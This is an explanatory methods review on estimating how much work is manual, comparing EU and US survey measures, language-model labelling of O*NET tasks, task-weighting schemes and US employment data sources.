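The EU Labour Force Survey, which national statistical offices carry out among households, included a module of 11 questions in 2022 on what people do at work and how they do it. Two of the questions, on manual work, covered how much of their working time people spent on hard physical work and how much on tasks involving finger dexterity. In *Job tasks in the EU*, a study for the EU agency Eurofound, Sostero (2025) analysed the answers of about 445,000 people aged 15 to 74 who had a job or had left one in the previous two years.

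| Part of working time | Hard physical work | Finger dexterity |
|---|---|---|
| All or most | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Half or slightly more | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Some | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Little | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| None | 40.0% | 55.7% |
| No answer | 7.3% | 7.9% |

About a quarter of respondents (26.5%) spent at least half their time on hard physical work. More than half said their work involved no finger dexterity, whereas nearly every American job requires fine manipulation. Much of that difference comes from the definitions, because Eurostat's *Employment statistics* (2023) gives drawing and repairing objects as examples of finger dexterity and excludes typing and handwriting.

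"Hard physical work" is defined more loosely. The Hungarian Central Statistical Office's guidance includes lifting objects the respondent perceives as heavy, moving people, and standing for a long time. A waiter who never lifts more than a tray could reasonably answer "all or most" because of the standing, and two people who carry the same boxes could give different answers because they judge the weight differently.

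The share of employed people who did hard physical work for all or most of their time ranged from 25.3% in Italy and 22.1% in Ireland to 7.3% in the Netherlands and 7.0% in Sweden. For finger dexterity, Slovenia had the highest share, at 21.2%, while Cyprus, Czechia, Bulgaria and Slovakia were all below 5%. Slovakia also had one of the highest shares for hard physical work (22.0%), so its place in a ranking of manual work depends heavily on which question a researcher uses.

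The questions about hard physical work and finger dexterity also identify different workers. In Greece, according to the national statistical office ELSTAT, farm workers, craft workers and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners, reported more hard physical work. Craft workers, technicians and professionals reported more finger dexterity. Across the EU, the correlation between the two answers is only 0.28, where 1 would mean that they always rise together.

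### Eurofound's manual index

Sostero nevertheless combines the two answers into a manual index. He scores "all or most" as 1, "half or slightly more" as 0.5, "some" as 0.25, "little" as 0.1 and "none" as 0. Each person's index is the average of their two scores, and an occupation's index is the average across the people in it.

The results mostly look plausible. Building finishers, such as plasterers and floor layers, have the highest index at 0.489, and hairdressers are fourth at 0.462. Mathematicians and statisticians have the lowest at 0.025. Among industries, construction scores 0.36, while health and social work scores 0.25, the same as manufacturing. Care work is manual too, since it involves lifting and moving people. The index peaks around the third-lowest tenth of the income distribution, so the most manual jobs tend to be low-paid, but not the lowest-paid.

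Like the O*NET indices, this index does not measure the manual share. Workers who do only manual work, and so have a manual share of 100%, can score differently on it. A furniture remover who does hard physical work all day without needing much finger dexterity scores (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Someone who divides the day equally between heavy lifting and delicate repairs also scores 0.5. A stone carver whose work needs both strength and dexterity all day scores 1.

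The answers about physical work alone come closer to measuring a share of working time, but converting them still requires assumptions. The average is about 28% of working time using Sostero's scores and excluding people who did not answer. If "all or most" instead means about 80% of the day and "half or slightly more" about 55%, the average falls to 25%. Both figures weight part-time and full-time workers equally.

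Differences between countries in the index are harder to interpret. Sostero calculated what each country's index would be if each occupation had the same task content in every EU country. These predictions explain only 17% of the variation in the manual index among the 24 countries with detailed occupation data. The mix of occupations therefore seems to explain little of why work is more manual in some countries than in others.

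However, some of the variation may come from the survey itself. In Italy, 7.8% of office clerks said they did hard physical work for at least half their time, compared with 6.6% in France and no more than about 5% elsewhere. Italy and France also have the two highest manual indices overall. Clerks there may do more lifting, or people in those countries may apply the word "hard" more freely.

Sostero's index for Ireland is also doubtful. It is 0.184, below the EU average of 0.205, but applying his scores to the full distribution of answers published by Ireland's Central Statistics Office gives 0.25, which only Italy and France exceed in his table. The treatment of missing answers might explain the gap. Only 6,952 of the 10,519 Irish people in the module answered, and scoring the rest as zero would lower the 0.25 to about 0.17. Germany, where fewer than half answered, has the second-lowest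 index in the EU. Until someone explains the gap, small differences between countries in the index are weak evidence that their work differs.

### Choosing between the surveys

| | American ORS | EU module |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Employers | Workers |
| What the result measures | Percentage of workers whose jobs have a demand, often by duration | Percentage of workers who report each amount of time |
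| What "heavy" means | A weight in pounds | Whatever the worker considers heavy |
| Typing | Fine manipulation, since the 2024 estimates | Excluded from finger dexterity |
| Self-employed people | Left out | Included |
| Years available | Annual releases, not meant for tracking trends | 2022 only |

Employers can report what a load weighs, and trained interviewers apply the same rule to every job. But the manager who answers may never have done the work, and an official requirement may differ from what happens on a busy day. Workers know how they spend their time but have no common standard for effort. The American employer data are better for judging who could do a job, while the European workers' answers, though subjective, are better for estimating how much of people's time goes on physical work.

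Neither survey can yet show whether work is becoming less physical. The share of American jobs that are sedentary was 30.6% in the 2024 release and 30.3% in the 2025 release, but the Bureau advises against such comparisons. The two releases also share some data, because the 2025 estimates combine the previous year's sample with a new one.

Small samples limit the detail in both. The Bureau withholds an estimate that is too unreliable or might identify an employer, and sometimes publishes a range such as "less than 25%" instead. Estimates are missing for large occupations as well as small ones. In 2024, the Bureau published no figures for how often stockers and order fillers had to reach overhead, crouch or use their fingers. When an employer cannot answer a question, the Bureau may fill the gap with data from similar jobs. A researcher who needs a figure for every occupation has to fill in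 the unpublished estimates in a similar way, by assuming that related occupations have similar demands.

The European sample is much larger, but it covers 27 countries. If Latvia's 4,561 respondents were spread evenly over the 127 occupation groups in Sostero's rankings, each group would have about 36 people, and one person's answer could move a group's percentage by nearly three points.

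## Sorting task statements into manual and non-manual

A researcher can get a true manual share by labelling each O*NET task statement as manual or non-manual, instead of scoring whole occupations, and then adding up the weights of the manual ones. Putka and colleagues found that many studies of AI also judge tasks or abilities first and then combine the judgements for each occupation.

Many statements are easy to label. Photographers "load and unload film", which is manual, while business professors "develop and maintain course Web sites", which is not. Other statements combine mental and manual work, such as "diagnose and repair heating systems". A technician works out why a boiler won't start, perhaps from readings on a screen, and then replaces a part by hand. If the statement gets a single label, either all of this work is counted as manual or none of it is.

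The right label can also depend on the occupation. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" means handling cash for a casino cashier but emailing order confirmations for an online merchant, so a labeler who doesn't know the occupation has to guess.

### Labelling with three language models

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, tackled both problems using language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They split mixed tasks using O*NET's Detailed Work Activities, which are standard descriptions of single activities that O*NET links to its task statements. The heating task becomes a diagnosis, which needs no handling, and a repair, which does. Splitting turned 18,796 statements from 923 occupations into 23,850 pairs of a task and an activity. The labelling then had four steps:

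1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) each receive the same instructions, about 5,200 words of definitions, tests and worked examples. They also receive a profile of one occupation and a list of all its pairs.
2. For each pair, every model writes out its reasoning and chooses a level from 0 to 4 on three scales: how much thinking the work needs, how physical it is, and how far rules restrict the use of AI.
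3. If the models disagree on any scale, they label the pair again after receiving reasoning from the first round.
4. The majority label becomes the final one.

For 98.5% of pairs, a majority of the models chose the same label on each of the three scales. For the rest, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga used the label from the model with the highest overall agreement on the disputed scale. A complete run costs less than $100, so other researchers can afford to repeat it with a different definition of manual work.

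The two descriptions of the third step conflict. In one, each model receives the labels and reasoning of all three models, and in the other it receives only the reasoning of the other two. A model that receives two matching labels may copy them, which would make the final agreement under the first description weaker evidence that the label is right.

Splitting statements by activity also leaves many of them whole. There are 5,054 more statement-activity pairs than statements, so at most 27% of statements can have more than one activity. Any of the rest that mix manual and non-manual work still get a single label.

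### The physical scale

The table lists the five physical levels, the test for each, and the share of American labour time that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found at each level. They estimated labour time by combining employment counts with O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is.

| Level | Kind of work | Test | Share of labour time |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Purely digital | Can a person do all of it on a computer? | 48.9% |
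| D1 | Sensing or moving around | Does it require perceiving or moving through a place, but not touching particular objects? | 14.8% |
| D2 | Handling things in a controlled setting | Could someone engineer the whole workspace? | 16.2% |
| D3 | Handling things in a variable setting | Could the worker pause for five seconds without consequence? | 19.5% |
| D4 | Sensing, moving and handling at once, under time pressure | Would a five-second pause cause failure? | 0.6% |

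If manual work means handling or operating physical things, it corresponds to D2, D3 and D4, which add up to 36.3% of labour time. (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also give 31.6% for these levels, but that does not match their own table.) Including D1 would raise the share to 51.1%. D1 covers work such as inspection, where a person has to be present and look but need not move anything. Driving that requires a commercial licence is at D3, so truck drivers count as manual workers with or without D1.

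The levels describe how difficult a task would be for a machine, which may differ from how difficult it is for a person. Picking strawberries is at D3 because every berry has a different shape and bruises easily, although people need little training to do it. Strength is not a criterion in any of the tests, so a florist arranging stems could be at D3 while someone who lifts heavy boxes at a fixed workstation could be at D2. The scale is suitable for separating manual from non-manual work, but a higher level does not mean greater physical effort.

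Some of the labels are also debatable. One O*NET statement has chiropractors diagnose health problems by reviewing medical histories, examining patients and interpreting x-rays. It splits into three activities:

| Activity | Physical level |
|---|---|
| Gathering information from patient histories | D1 |
| Examining patients | D3 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | D3 |

The chiropractor's diagnosis is at the same level as the examination, even though diagnosing a faulty heating system is at D0. Perhaps the models treated the chiropractor's diagnosis as inseparable from the examination. If so, splitting the statement did not fully separate thinking from handling, and the manual share includes some thinking.

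Outdated task statements cause a different error. O*NET's list for photographers still includes developing film with chemicals, which the models labelled D2, and its list for graphic designers includes "mark up, paste, and assemble final layouts". The list for paralegals includes "file pleadings with court clerks", which the models labelled D3, although many courts now require electronic filing. The models labelled these tasks as O*NET describes them, so the results include some manual work that hardly anyone does any more. How much this raises the total depends on these tasks' weights.

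### Whether repeated runs agree

To test reliability, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran the procedure three times on 420 tasks from 12 occupations. On average, two runs gave the same physical level to 79.5% of tasks before the models reconsidered their disagreements, and to 88.6% afterwards. Agreement on whether a task is manual must be at least as high, because some changes in level, such as from D2 to D3, don't affect whether a task counts as manual.

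The labels can be wrong even when runs agree, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. One known risk is that models associate prestigious occupations with difficult work of every kind. The instructions therefore warn the models to judge the task instead of the job title, since a surgeon who dictates notes, for example, is doing simple clerical work.

The labels also depend on which models assign them. Larger models from the same three companies were more likely to put tasks at D3 or above, especially tasks that today's robots cannot do. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga kept the smaller models' labels because they wanted to measure what a task requires, regardless of what robots can currently do. That is a sensible reason, but using the larger models' labels would have put more work at the difficult end of the scale.

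The models' confidence ratings do not help identify doubtful labels. Ratings from Google's models were high about 99% of the time, however hard the task was to classify. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga compared their physical scale with older ratings of exposure to language models, and the two matched for 81% of tasks. But that comparison tested the boundary between D0 and D1, not the one between D1 and D2, which determines the manual share.

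### Six categories instead of five levels

Bouquet and Sheffi used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, with a prompt they adapted from Autor and Thompson. The model received a job title and a task statement and chose one of six categories, three cognitive and three manual. Bouquet and Sheffi then added up the task weights in each category and compared the results for 216 occupations with older indices like those Acemoglu and Autor built.

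| Manual category | Examples in the prompt | Fit with the older index (R²) | Occupations with no such tasks | Share of labour input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly | 0.43 | 38.0% | 13.1% |
| Non-routine | Skilled crafts, cleaning, truck driving | 0.53 | 31.0% | 11.8% |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Caregiving, food service, hairstyling | 0.06 | 75.9% | 3.4% |

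R² is the fraction of the variation between occupations that the two measures have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The fit is moderate for routine and non-routine manual work and almost absent for interpersonal manual work. Much of the interpersonal mismatch arises because about three-quarters of the occupations have no such tasks, and therefore a share of exactly zero, while the older index gives nearly every occupation a different score. The index can rank a welder above an accountant on interpersonal manual work even if neither does any.

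The three manual categories add up to about 28% of labour input, compared with 36.3% in Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's results. The labels may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also weight tasks differently and cover different sets of occupations.

They disagree more about how much manual work is routine. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga count manual work as routine if what to do is obvious or follows a set procedure. By that rule, routine manual work takes up about 29% of labour time and non-routine manual work about 7%. Bouquet and Sheffi's shares are about 13% and 15%, but their non-routine figure includes interpersonal work. Cleaning that follows a simple procedure, for example, is routine by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's rule, but Bouquet and Sheffi's prompt lists janitorial services as non-routine. For a researcher who needs only the manual share, merging the two categories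 is safer than relying on the division between them.

The period the labels refer to is also unclear. Bouquet and Sheffi write that the model classified tasks as people would have understood them before personal computers and modern robots, but the prompt they print contains no such instruction. The period probably matters little for whether a task counts as manual, but it could change whether a task counts as routine.

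Even a good fit with an older index would not confirm the 28%, because R² depends only on how closely two measures rise and fall together. If the model had doubled every occupation's manual share, R² would be the same.

### Right order, wrong level

A model can put items in roughly the right order and still give them the wrong values. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found large errors of this kind when they compared model scores with about 4,500 ratings from American workers. The workers had judged AI-written responses to tasks from occupations they knew, using a scale from 1 to 9 on which 7 or more meant acceptable without edits. The model scores came from 33 set-ups, each a different combination of model, prompt and training.

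All 33 set-ups ordered the responses better than chance. When workers preferred one of two responses, 25 of the set-ups agreed with them at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best set-up agreed 65.8% of the time, only slightly more than a simple formula based on the words in the response, which agreed 64.3% of the time. Saying that the set-ups put responses in the "right order" therefore overstates their accuracy.

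The set-ups were much worse at matching the level of workers' ratings than at matching their order. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while acceptance rates across the set-ups ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and a version of Qwen further trained on workers' ratings were almost equally good at ordering, but their average scores differed by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

A model can match the workers' average score and still accept the wrong share of responses. GPT-OSS's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of responses. Its scores were bunched near the cutoff, so a small shift moved many of them across it.

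Lyu and Thompson did not test labels for manual work. Deciding whether a task involves handling things is probably easier than deciding whether a manager would accept a piece of writing, so the errors may be smaller. Each response in their study had only one worker's rating, so when the worker and the model disagreed, we can't tell which was wrong.

Two other papers found similar problems when models scored the tasks themselves, though these scores also concerned AI rather than manual content. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared eight models with human reviewers on 71 tasks. Two models ranked the tasks in almost the same order, but one gave systematically lower scores. The models' combined score was below the human average in eight of ten roles.

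*The Delegation Divide* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated tasks from 0 to 3 for how far people could delegate them to AI. When the same model rated the same tasks twice, agreement was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet and 0.88 for Claude Haiku, where 1 is perfect. But adding a statement to the prompt that the model was a coding agent with tools raised the average rating from 1.33 to 1.64. Repeating the original prompt alone would not have shown that the ratings depended on its wording.

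Grouping the tasks also had a large effect on the ratings. Agreement between ratings made one task at a time and ratings made in batches of 25 was only 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.56 for Haiku. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga sent all of an occupation's tasks in one request, which gives the model useful context but may also lead it to compare tasks within the occupation. A roofer's lightest task could then be rated less manual than the same task in an office job.

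An error in level does more harm to an aggregate share than to a ranking. Suppose that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's labels are correct, and that another model makes the same mistake on every task:

| Labels | Share of labour time at D2 or above |
|---|---|
| One level too low | 20.1% |
| Correct | 36.3% |
| One level too high | 51.1% |

Occupations ranked by their average level would stay in nearly the same order in all three cases, but the estimated amount of manual work would range from a fifth to half of the economy.

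Rankings of occupations can also be unreliable. When Lyu and Thompson gave the retrained Qwen model several responses to compare at once, along with examples, it ordered individual responses better, but the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087. The model had mostly ranked the responses within each group, and those ranks contain little information about how occupations differ.

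### Checking the level with a hand-labelled sample

A researcher can detect an error in level by having people label a random sample of tasks. These people need the same definition of manual work as the model and must not see its labels. At least two people should label each task, because if they often disagree, the researcher needs to improve the definition before attributing errors to the model. The sample should exclude any tasks that the researcher used as examples in the prompt or to improve it.

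The overall rate of agreement is not enough. Here are invented results for two models that labelled the same 400 tasks, of which people labelled 120 as manual:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Manual tasks that the model missed | 24 | 8 |
| Non-manual tasks that the model labelled manual | 24 | 40 |
| Agreement with people | 88% | 88% |
| Manual share according to the model | 30% | 38% |
| Manual share according to people | 30% | 30% |

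Model A's errors cancel out, but Model B's leave an eight-point excess. The standard error of that excess is about 1.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The excess is visible when the two shares are compared directly, but not from the 88% agreement alone.

The same sample can help choose a model. When Lyu and Thompson chose among their set-ups by how well each ordered responses, the acceptance share was wrong by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing by the accuracy of the share cut the error to 5.8 points. They also recommend repeating the comparison at several cutoffs. For the physical scale, that would mean checking the shares at D1 and above, D2 and above, and D3 and above.

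If the model's errors are consistent, the researcher can correct the total:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here q is the share of tasks in the full database that the model labels manual, and p is the corrected share. In the sample, s is the fraction of manual tasks that the model labels manual, and f is the fraction of non-manual tasks that it labels manual. For Model B, s is 112 ÷ 120 = 0.93 and f is 40 ÷ 280 = 0.14. If Model B labelled 40% of all tasks as manual, the corrected share would be about 33%. To correct a share of labour time, the researcher has to weight the tasks by time when calculating q, s and f.

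A corrected total may still hide errors in particular occupations. Lyu and Thompson adjusted the models' scores to bring the overall acceptance share within 0.1 points of the workers', but a constant that ignored the scores did about equally well. Similarly, a model might label too many nursing tasks as manual and too few construction tasks, and correcting the national share would fix neither error. Finding such errors takes a sample of more than 400 tasks. Spread evenly over the 23 major occupational groups, 400 tasks is only about 17 per group, so changing one label would move a group's manual share by nearly six points.

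## Weighting tasks by how much of the job they take up

A researcher who has labelled every task correctly still has to decide how much weight to give each one. Bouquet and Sheffi list seven tasks for farm labour contractors, who recruit and manage crews of farm workers. Three could reasonably be called manual: providing food, water and sanitation, handing out tools, and taking workers to the site. If every task has equal weight, the job is 43% manual. Weighting tasks by how often contractors do them lowers the figure to 28%.

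Ideally, each task would count according to the working time it takes, but O*NET does not record durations, so researchers use substitutes.

### Equal weights and double weight for core tasks

The simplest choice is to count every task equally, as Autor and Thompson did in their 2025 study of expertise. In an occupation with n tasks, each gets a weight of 1 ÷ n. A job's manual share then depends on how finely O*NET divides the work. For example, splitting one task statement about paperwork into three would lower the manual share even though the work stayed the same.

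Some researchers give more weight to the main duties. O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a task as "core" if at least 67% of workers in the occupation consider it relevant to their job and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. All other rated tasks are "supplemental". Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones when they studied which jobs language models could affect.

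Giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones usually changes an occupation's manual share only a little. Suppose an occupation has six core tasks and four supplemental ones, and two of each are manual. The total weight is 6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16, and the manual tasks contribute 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6. The manual share is therefore 37.5%, compared with 40% under equal weights.

The two-to-one weighting of core and supplemental tasks is a convention rather than a measured ratio. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, used O*NET's frequency data and a language model to estimate the hours people spend on each task. By their estimates, workers spend an average of 0.38 hours a day on a core task and 0.25 on a supplemental one, a ratio of about 1.5. But tasks within each group differ so much that the distinction explains only 1.3% of the variation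 in time. The cutoff is also abrupt, since a task that 66% of workers consider relevant gets half the weight of an otherwise similar task at 67%.

### Weights by importance

O*NET also asks workers to rate how important each task is to their occupation, from 1 to 5. A researcher can use the ratings directly:

wₖ = Iₖ ÷ Σⱼ Iⱼ

Here Iₖ is the average importance of task k, and the divisor is the sum of these averages over all the occupation's tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used importance weights in their 2018 study of machine learning. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also uses them, and scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through trial and error.

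In practice, these weights are close to equal. A task with an importance of 4.5 gets only 1.5 times the weight of a task with an importance of 3. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, the correlation between occupations' weighted and unweighted scores is 0.9995. The correlation is this high because the ratings fall in a narrow range, so weighting would probably make little difference to manual shares either.

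A task's importance also differs from the time it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, but probably spend far longer cutting hair. A professor may spend hours on emails that matter little to the job. O*NET doesn't define importance for the workers it surveys, so some may be thinking of time and others of what would happen if they did the task badly.

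### From frequency to shares of the job

Bouquet and Sheffi base their weights on how often people do each task. The calculation has three steps.

1. Combine the share of workers who do the task with their frequency ratings. O*NET first asks workers whether a task is part of their job, and only those who say yes choose one of seven frequencies. Let Rₖ be the fraction who say yes to task k, and Fₖᵣ the fraction of those people who choose frequency r. The fraction of all workers in the occupation who do the task at that frequency is:

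   pₖᵣ = Rₖ × Fₖᵣ

   The remaining workers, a fraction 1 − Rₖ, never do the task.

2. Convert each frequency category to a yearly count, cᵣ, and take the average across workers:

   μₖ = Σᵣ (cᵣ × pₖᵣ)

   The result is the number of times a year that the average worker does the task. Workers who never do it count as zero.

3. Divide by the total for the occupation, so that the weights add up to one:

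   wₖ = μₖ ÷ Σⱼ μⱼ

The yearly counts are as follows:

| O*NET category | Yearly count | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly or less | 1 | Once a year |
| More than yearly | 4 | Once a quarter |
| More than monthly | 24 | Twice a month |
| More than weekly | 104 | Twice a week |
| Daily | 260 | Once every working day |
| Several times daily | 780 | Three times every working day |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 | Once every working hour |

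*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same counts to estimate how common different activities are across the American workforce. The counts assume a year of 260 eight-hour days, so a task done at least once an hour is counted as 2,080 times a year. This top category has no upper limit, so a cashier who scans hundreds of items an hour gets the same count as someone who checks a gauge once an hour.

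A small group of workers can have a large effect on the average number of times a task is done. Suppose 80% of the people in an occupation do a task. Of everyone in the occupation, 4% do it yearly or less, 8% more than yearly, 8% more than monthly, 16% more than weekly, 24% daily, 12% several times daily and 8% hourly. The average across the occupation is 341 times a year, and the 8% who do the task hourly contribute 166 of these, or nearly half.

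For farm labour contractors, the largest weight goes to supervising workers:

| Task | Times a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising contracted workers | 471 | 24.1% |
| Employing foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 18.1% |
| Paying wages | 343 | 17.5% |
| Providing food, water and sanitation | 287 | 14.6% |
| Recruiting and hiring | 246 | 12.6% |
| Handing out tools | 142 | 7.3% |
| Directing and transporting workers | 116 | 5.9% |

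A typical contractor seems unlikely to pay wages 343 times a year, which is more than once every working day. A few people who chose "hourly" could have produced that figure. The task's weight has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be between about 3% and 32%.

### Why frequency is not time

The share of time spent on a task depends on how often people do it and how long it takes:

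sₖ = (μₖ × dₖ) ÷ Σⱼ (μⱼ × dⱼ)

Here dₖ is the average duration of one occurrence of task k. Bouquet and Sheffi had no data on durations, so they set every dₖ to 1, which assumes that every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes the same time. The contractor's seven tasks add up to 1,960 occurrences a year, so in a full-time job each occurrence would last just over an hour, whether the contractor is supervising a crew or handing out tools.

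An invented job with two tasks shows how large the error can be. The worker loads goods once a day, for four hours, and updates records at a desk once an hour, for five minutes each time.

| | Loading goods | Updating records |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 260 | 2,080 |
| Weight by frequency | 11% | 89% |
| Time per day | 4 hours | 40 minutes |
| Share of time on the two tasks | 86% | 14% |

Weighting by frequency makes this job look like desk work with a little loading, when it is mostly loading. Equal weights would give loading 50%, which is still too low but much closer. Frequency weights can also make a desk job look manual, as they would if the hourly task were lifting a box and the daily one were four hours of paperwork.

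Some error of this kind is hard to avoid, because frequency and duration are linked. An hourly task cannot last more than an hour each time, but a daily task can fill the whole day. Longer durations therefore tend to offset lower counts. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their weights may be too low for long, infrequent tasks.

### What the robustness tests show

Bouquet and Sheffi tested their assumptions in two ways. In one test, they replaced the yearly counts and compared the new task shares with the originals:

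| Version | Counts, from yearly to hourly | R² with the original shares |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780, 2,080 | |
| Compressed scale | 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 | 0.97 |
| 365-day year | 1, 6, 52, 156, 365, 1,095, 2,920 | 0.67 |

The order of the tasks changed little in either version, with rank correlations of at least 0.9. But the R² values are puzzling, because the 365-day version should hardly change the shares. It multiplies the counts for daily, several times daily and hourly tasks by 1.4, and dividing by the occupation's total cancels a factor that all tasks share. The compressed scale makes a bigger change, since an hourly task counts as much as four daily ones instead of eight. Bouquet and Sheffi attribute the 0.67 to the weekly and monthly counts, but these look too small to explain it. They may have swapped the two results, which would mean the shares are more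 sensitive to a flatter scale than the paper reports.

In the other test, Bouquet and Sheffi assumed that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones and multiplied the durations of the non-routine tasks by a fixed number. When non-routine tasks took twice as long, the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones (R² = 0.86). When they took five times as long, the original shares explained 56%.

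The test shows that the weights can remain reliable when routine and non-routine tasks differ moderately in length. It does not establish this for the differences found in real jobs, because it gives every non-routine task the same multiplier. If loading goods and updating records are both routine, or both non-routine, loading's weight stays at 11% whatever multiplier the researcher chooses. Bouquet and Sheffi consider it unlikely that one task lasts more than ten times as long as another, but in the invented job the ratio is 48 to 1, and neither task is unusual.

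Both tests also compare the frequency weights with altered versions of themselves. A high R² means that the alteration made little difference, but all the versions could still be far from the time people actually spend on each task. Checking this would require measured durations.

Bouquet and Sheffi make one comparison with outside data, on wages. Using their frequency-based weights, they find that people earn more in occupations where work is concentrated in a few tasks. The pattern disappears or reverses when tasks are weighted by importance, relevance or core status instead. Frequency therefore seems to contain information that the other ratings lack, but wages can't be used to measure how many minutes a task takes.

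### Estimating the missing durations

The UK's Office for National Statistics used the same O*NET answers in 2022 to estimate how much time people spend on environmental tasks. It gave each frequency category an assumed share of working time instead of a yearly count, from 0.02 for "yearly or less" to 0.16 for "hourly or more". The largest share is 8 times the smallest, compared with 2,080 times for the yearly counts.

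The ONS chose a narrow range of weights because it believed that rarer tasks tend to last longer, such as an annual report that takes several days. Combined with the yearly counts, the weights imply that a yearly task takes about 42 hours, a daily task 48 minutes and an hourly task 10 minutes. In the invented job, they would give the loading 38% instead of 11%, which is closer to the true share but still less than half of it. The ONS describes the weights as "fairly arbitrary".

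Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to estimate durations task by task:

1. They converted O*NET's frequency ratings to occurrences per day, using survey data on working hours in each occupation.
2. They gave the language model GPT-5.2 every pair of tasks within an occupation and asked which takes longer each time someone does it. They discarded uncertain answers and combined the rest into a ranking.
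3. They searched for durations that follow the ranking and fill a seven-hour day, leaving an hour for breaks and unlisted activities. If fₖ is the number of times a day that people do task k, the condition is Σₖ (fₖ × dₖ) = 7. Among the solutions, they chose the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

They asked for rankings because the model's direct estimates of duration added up to more time than people work. But for 64% of occupations, no set of durations could fit the whole ranking and keep the minimum gaps they required, so they dropped part of the ranking.

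The estimates count against weighting tasks by frequency alone. The rank correlation between frequency and estimated time was significant in only 131 of 876 occupations. It averaged −0.32 in those occupations, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less of the day. Importance was a better guide to estimated time, with a significant correlation in 504 occupations and an average of 0.47 among them.

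Counting tasks and estimating time give different results for two physical occupations. For massage therapists, work such as planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients makes up 44% of the job when core tasks count double, but 16% of estimated time. For forest and conservation workers, tasks such as keeping tallies of trees and checking equipment make up 29% of the task list but about 4% of estimated time. These workers spend most of the day on work such as cutting trees and driving bulldozers. If these cases are typical, counting tasks understates the manual share of physical jobs, because their task lists include many short administrative tasks.

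But these durations are still estimates. Choosing the solution with the largest gap favours long tasks, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that a rule favouring equal shares did not substantially change their conclusions. The estimates also rely on the assumption that people do one task at a time, but a nursing assistant may check on a patient's mood while helping them out of bed.

The check against real workers covered only office jobs, so the method's accuracy for manual workers such as roofers or cleaners remains unknown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 52 lawyers, software developers, secretaries, human resources managers and customer service representatives to rank their own tasks by duration. The correlation with the estimated rankings ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, about as close as individual workers came to their colleagues' combined ranking.

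Measured task durations would be better than any of these substitutes. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest using the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend a day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, however, that its categories are too broad to separate individual work tasks. Until someone collects more detailed data, a researcher can at least calculate the manual share with several sets of weights and report the range.

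### A few tasks make up much of the job

Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that people divide their work unevenly among tasks, which makes the choice of weights matter more. Across 290 occupations, the largest task accounts for 12% of the job on average, the top three for 31% and the top five for 46%. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so under equal weights any three would account for only 16%. The pattern is not limited to small occupations, since the top three still account for 29% when larger occupations count for more.

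Suppose an occupation has 19 tasks and its top three take up 31% of the work. If only those three are manual, the manual share is 16% under equal weights and 31% under frequency weights. If only the other 16 are manual, the shares are 84% and 69%. In each case, changing only the weights moves the manual share by 15 percentage points.

These figures are based on the assumption that every occurrence of a task takes equally long, so the three most frequent tasks may not be the three that take the most time. In the invented job, the task with 89% of the weight takes up 14% of the time. Real work could be more or less concentrated than the 31% figure indicates.

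Because a few tasks take up much of a job, some labelling errors also matter much more than others. Mislabelling an average occupation's largest task changes its manual share by about 12 percentage points, while the median task accounts for only 2.1% of a job. Work is also concentrated across the economy. After weighting by employment, Bouquet and Sheffi find that 850 of 8,491 tasks account for 61% of all the work they cover. Someone with limited time to correct labels by hand should start with those 850, then add tasks that people do rarely but for hours at a time, which a list based on frequency would rank too low.

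## Joining task scores to employment counts

Once every occupation has a manual share, a researcher needs to know how many people work in each. The United States has four main sources of employment counts, and they differ most for manual work done outside an ordinary payroll. For example, one source lists 6,500 farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers, while another lists 836,100.

### Four ways to count workers

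OEWS, the survey of employers, has the most occupational detail. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics May 2025 Survey Methods*, it counts full-time and part-time jobs alike, so someone with two part-time jobs appears twice. It excludes self-employed and household workers, and in farming and forestry it covers only logging and firms that provide services to farms.

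Two household surveys fill those gaps. The Current Population Survey (CPS) is monthly, and the American Community Survey (ACS) is a much larger annual survey of about 3.5 million households. Both include farmers, domestic workers and the self-employed. But they have only 500 to 600 occupation codes, and they rely on people's descriptions of their own work.

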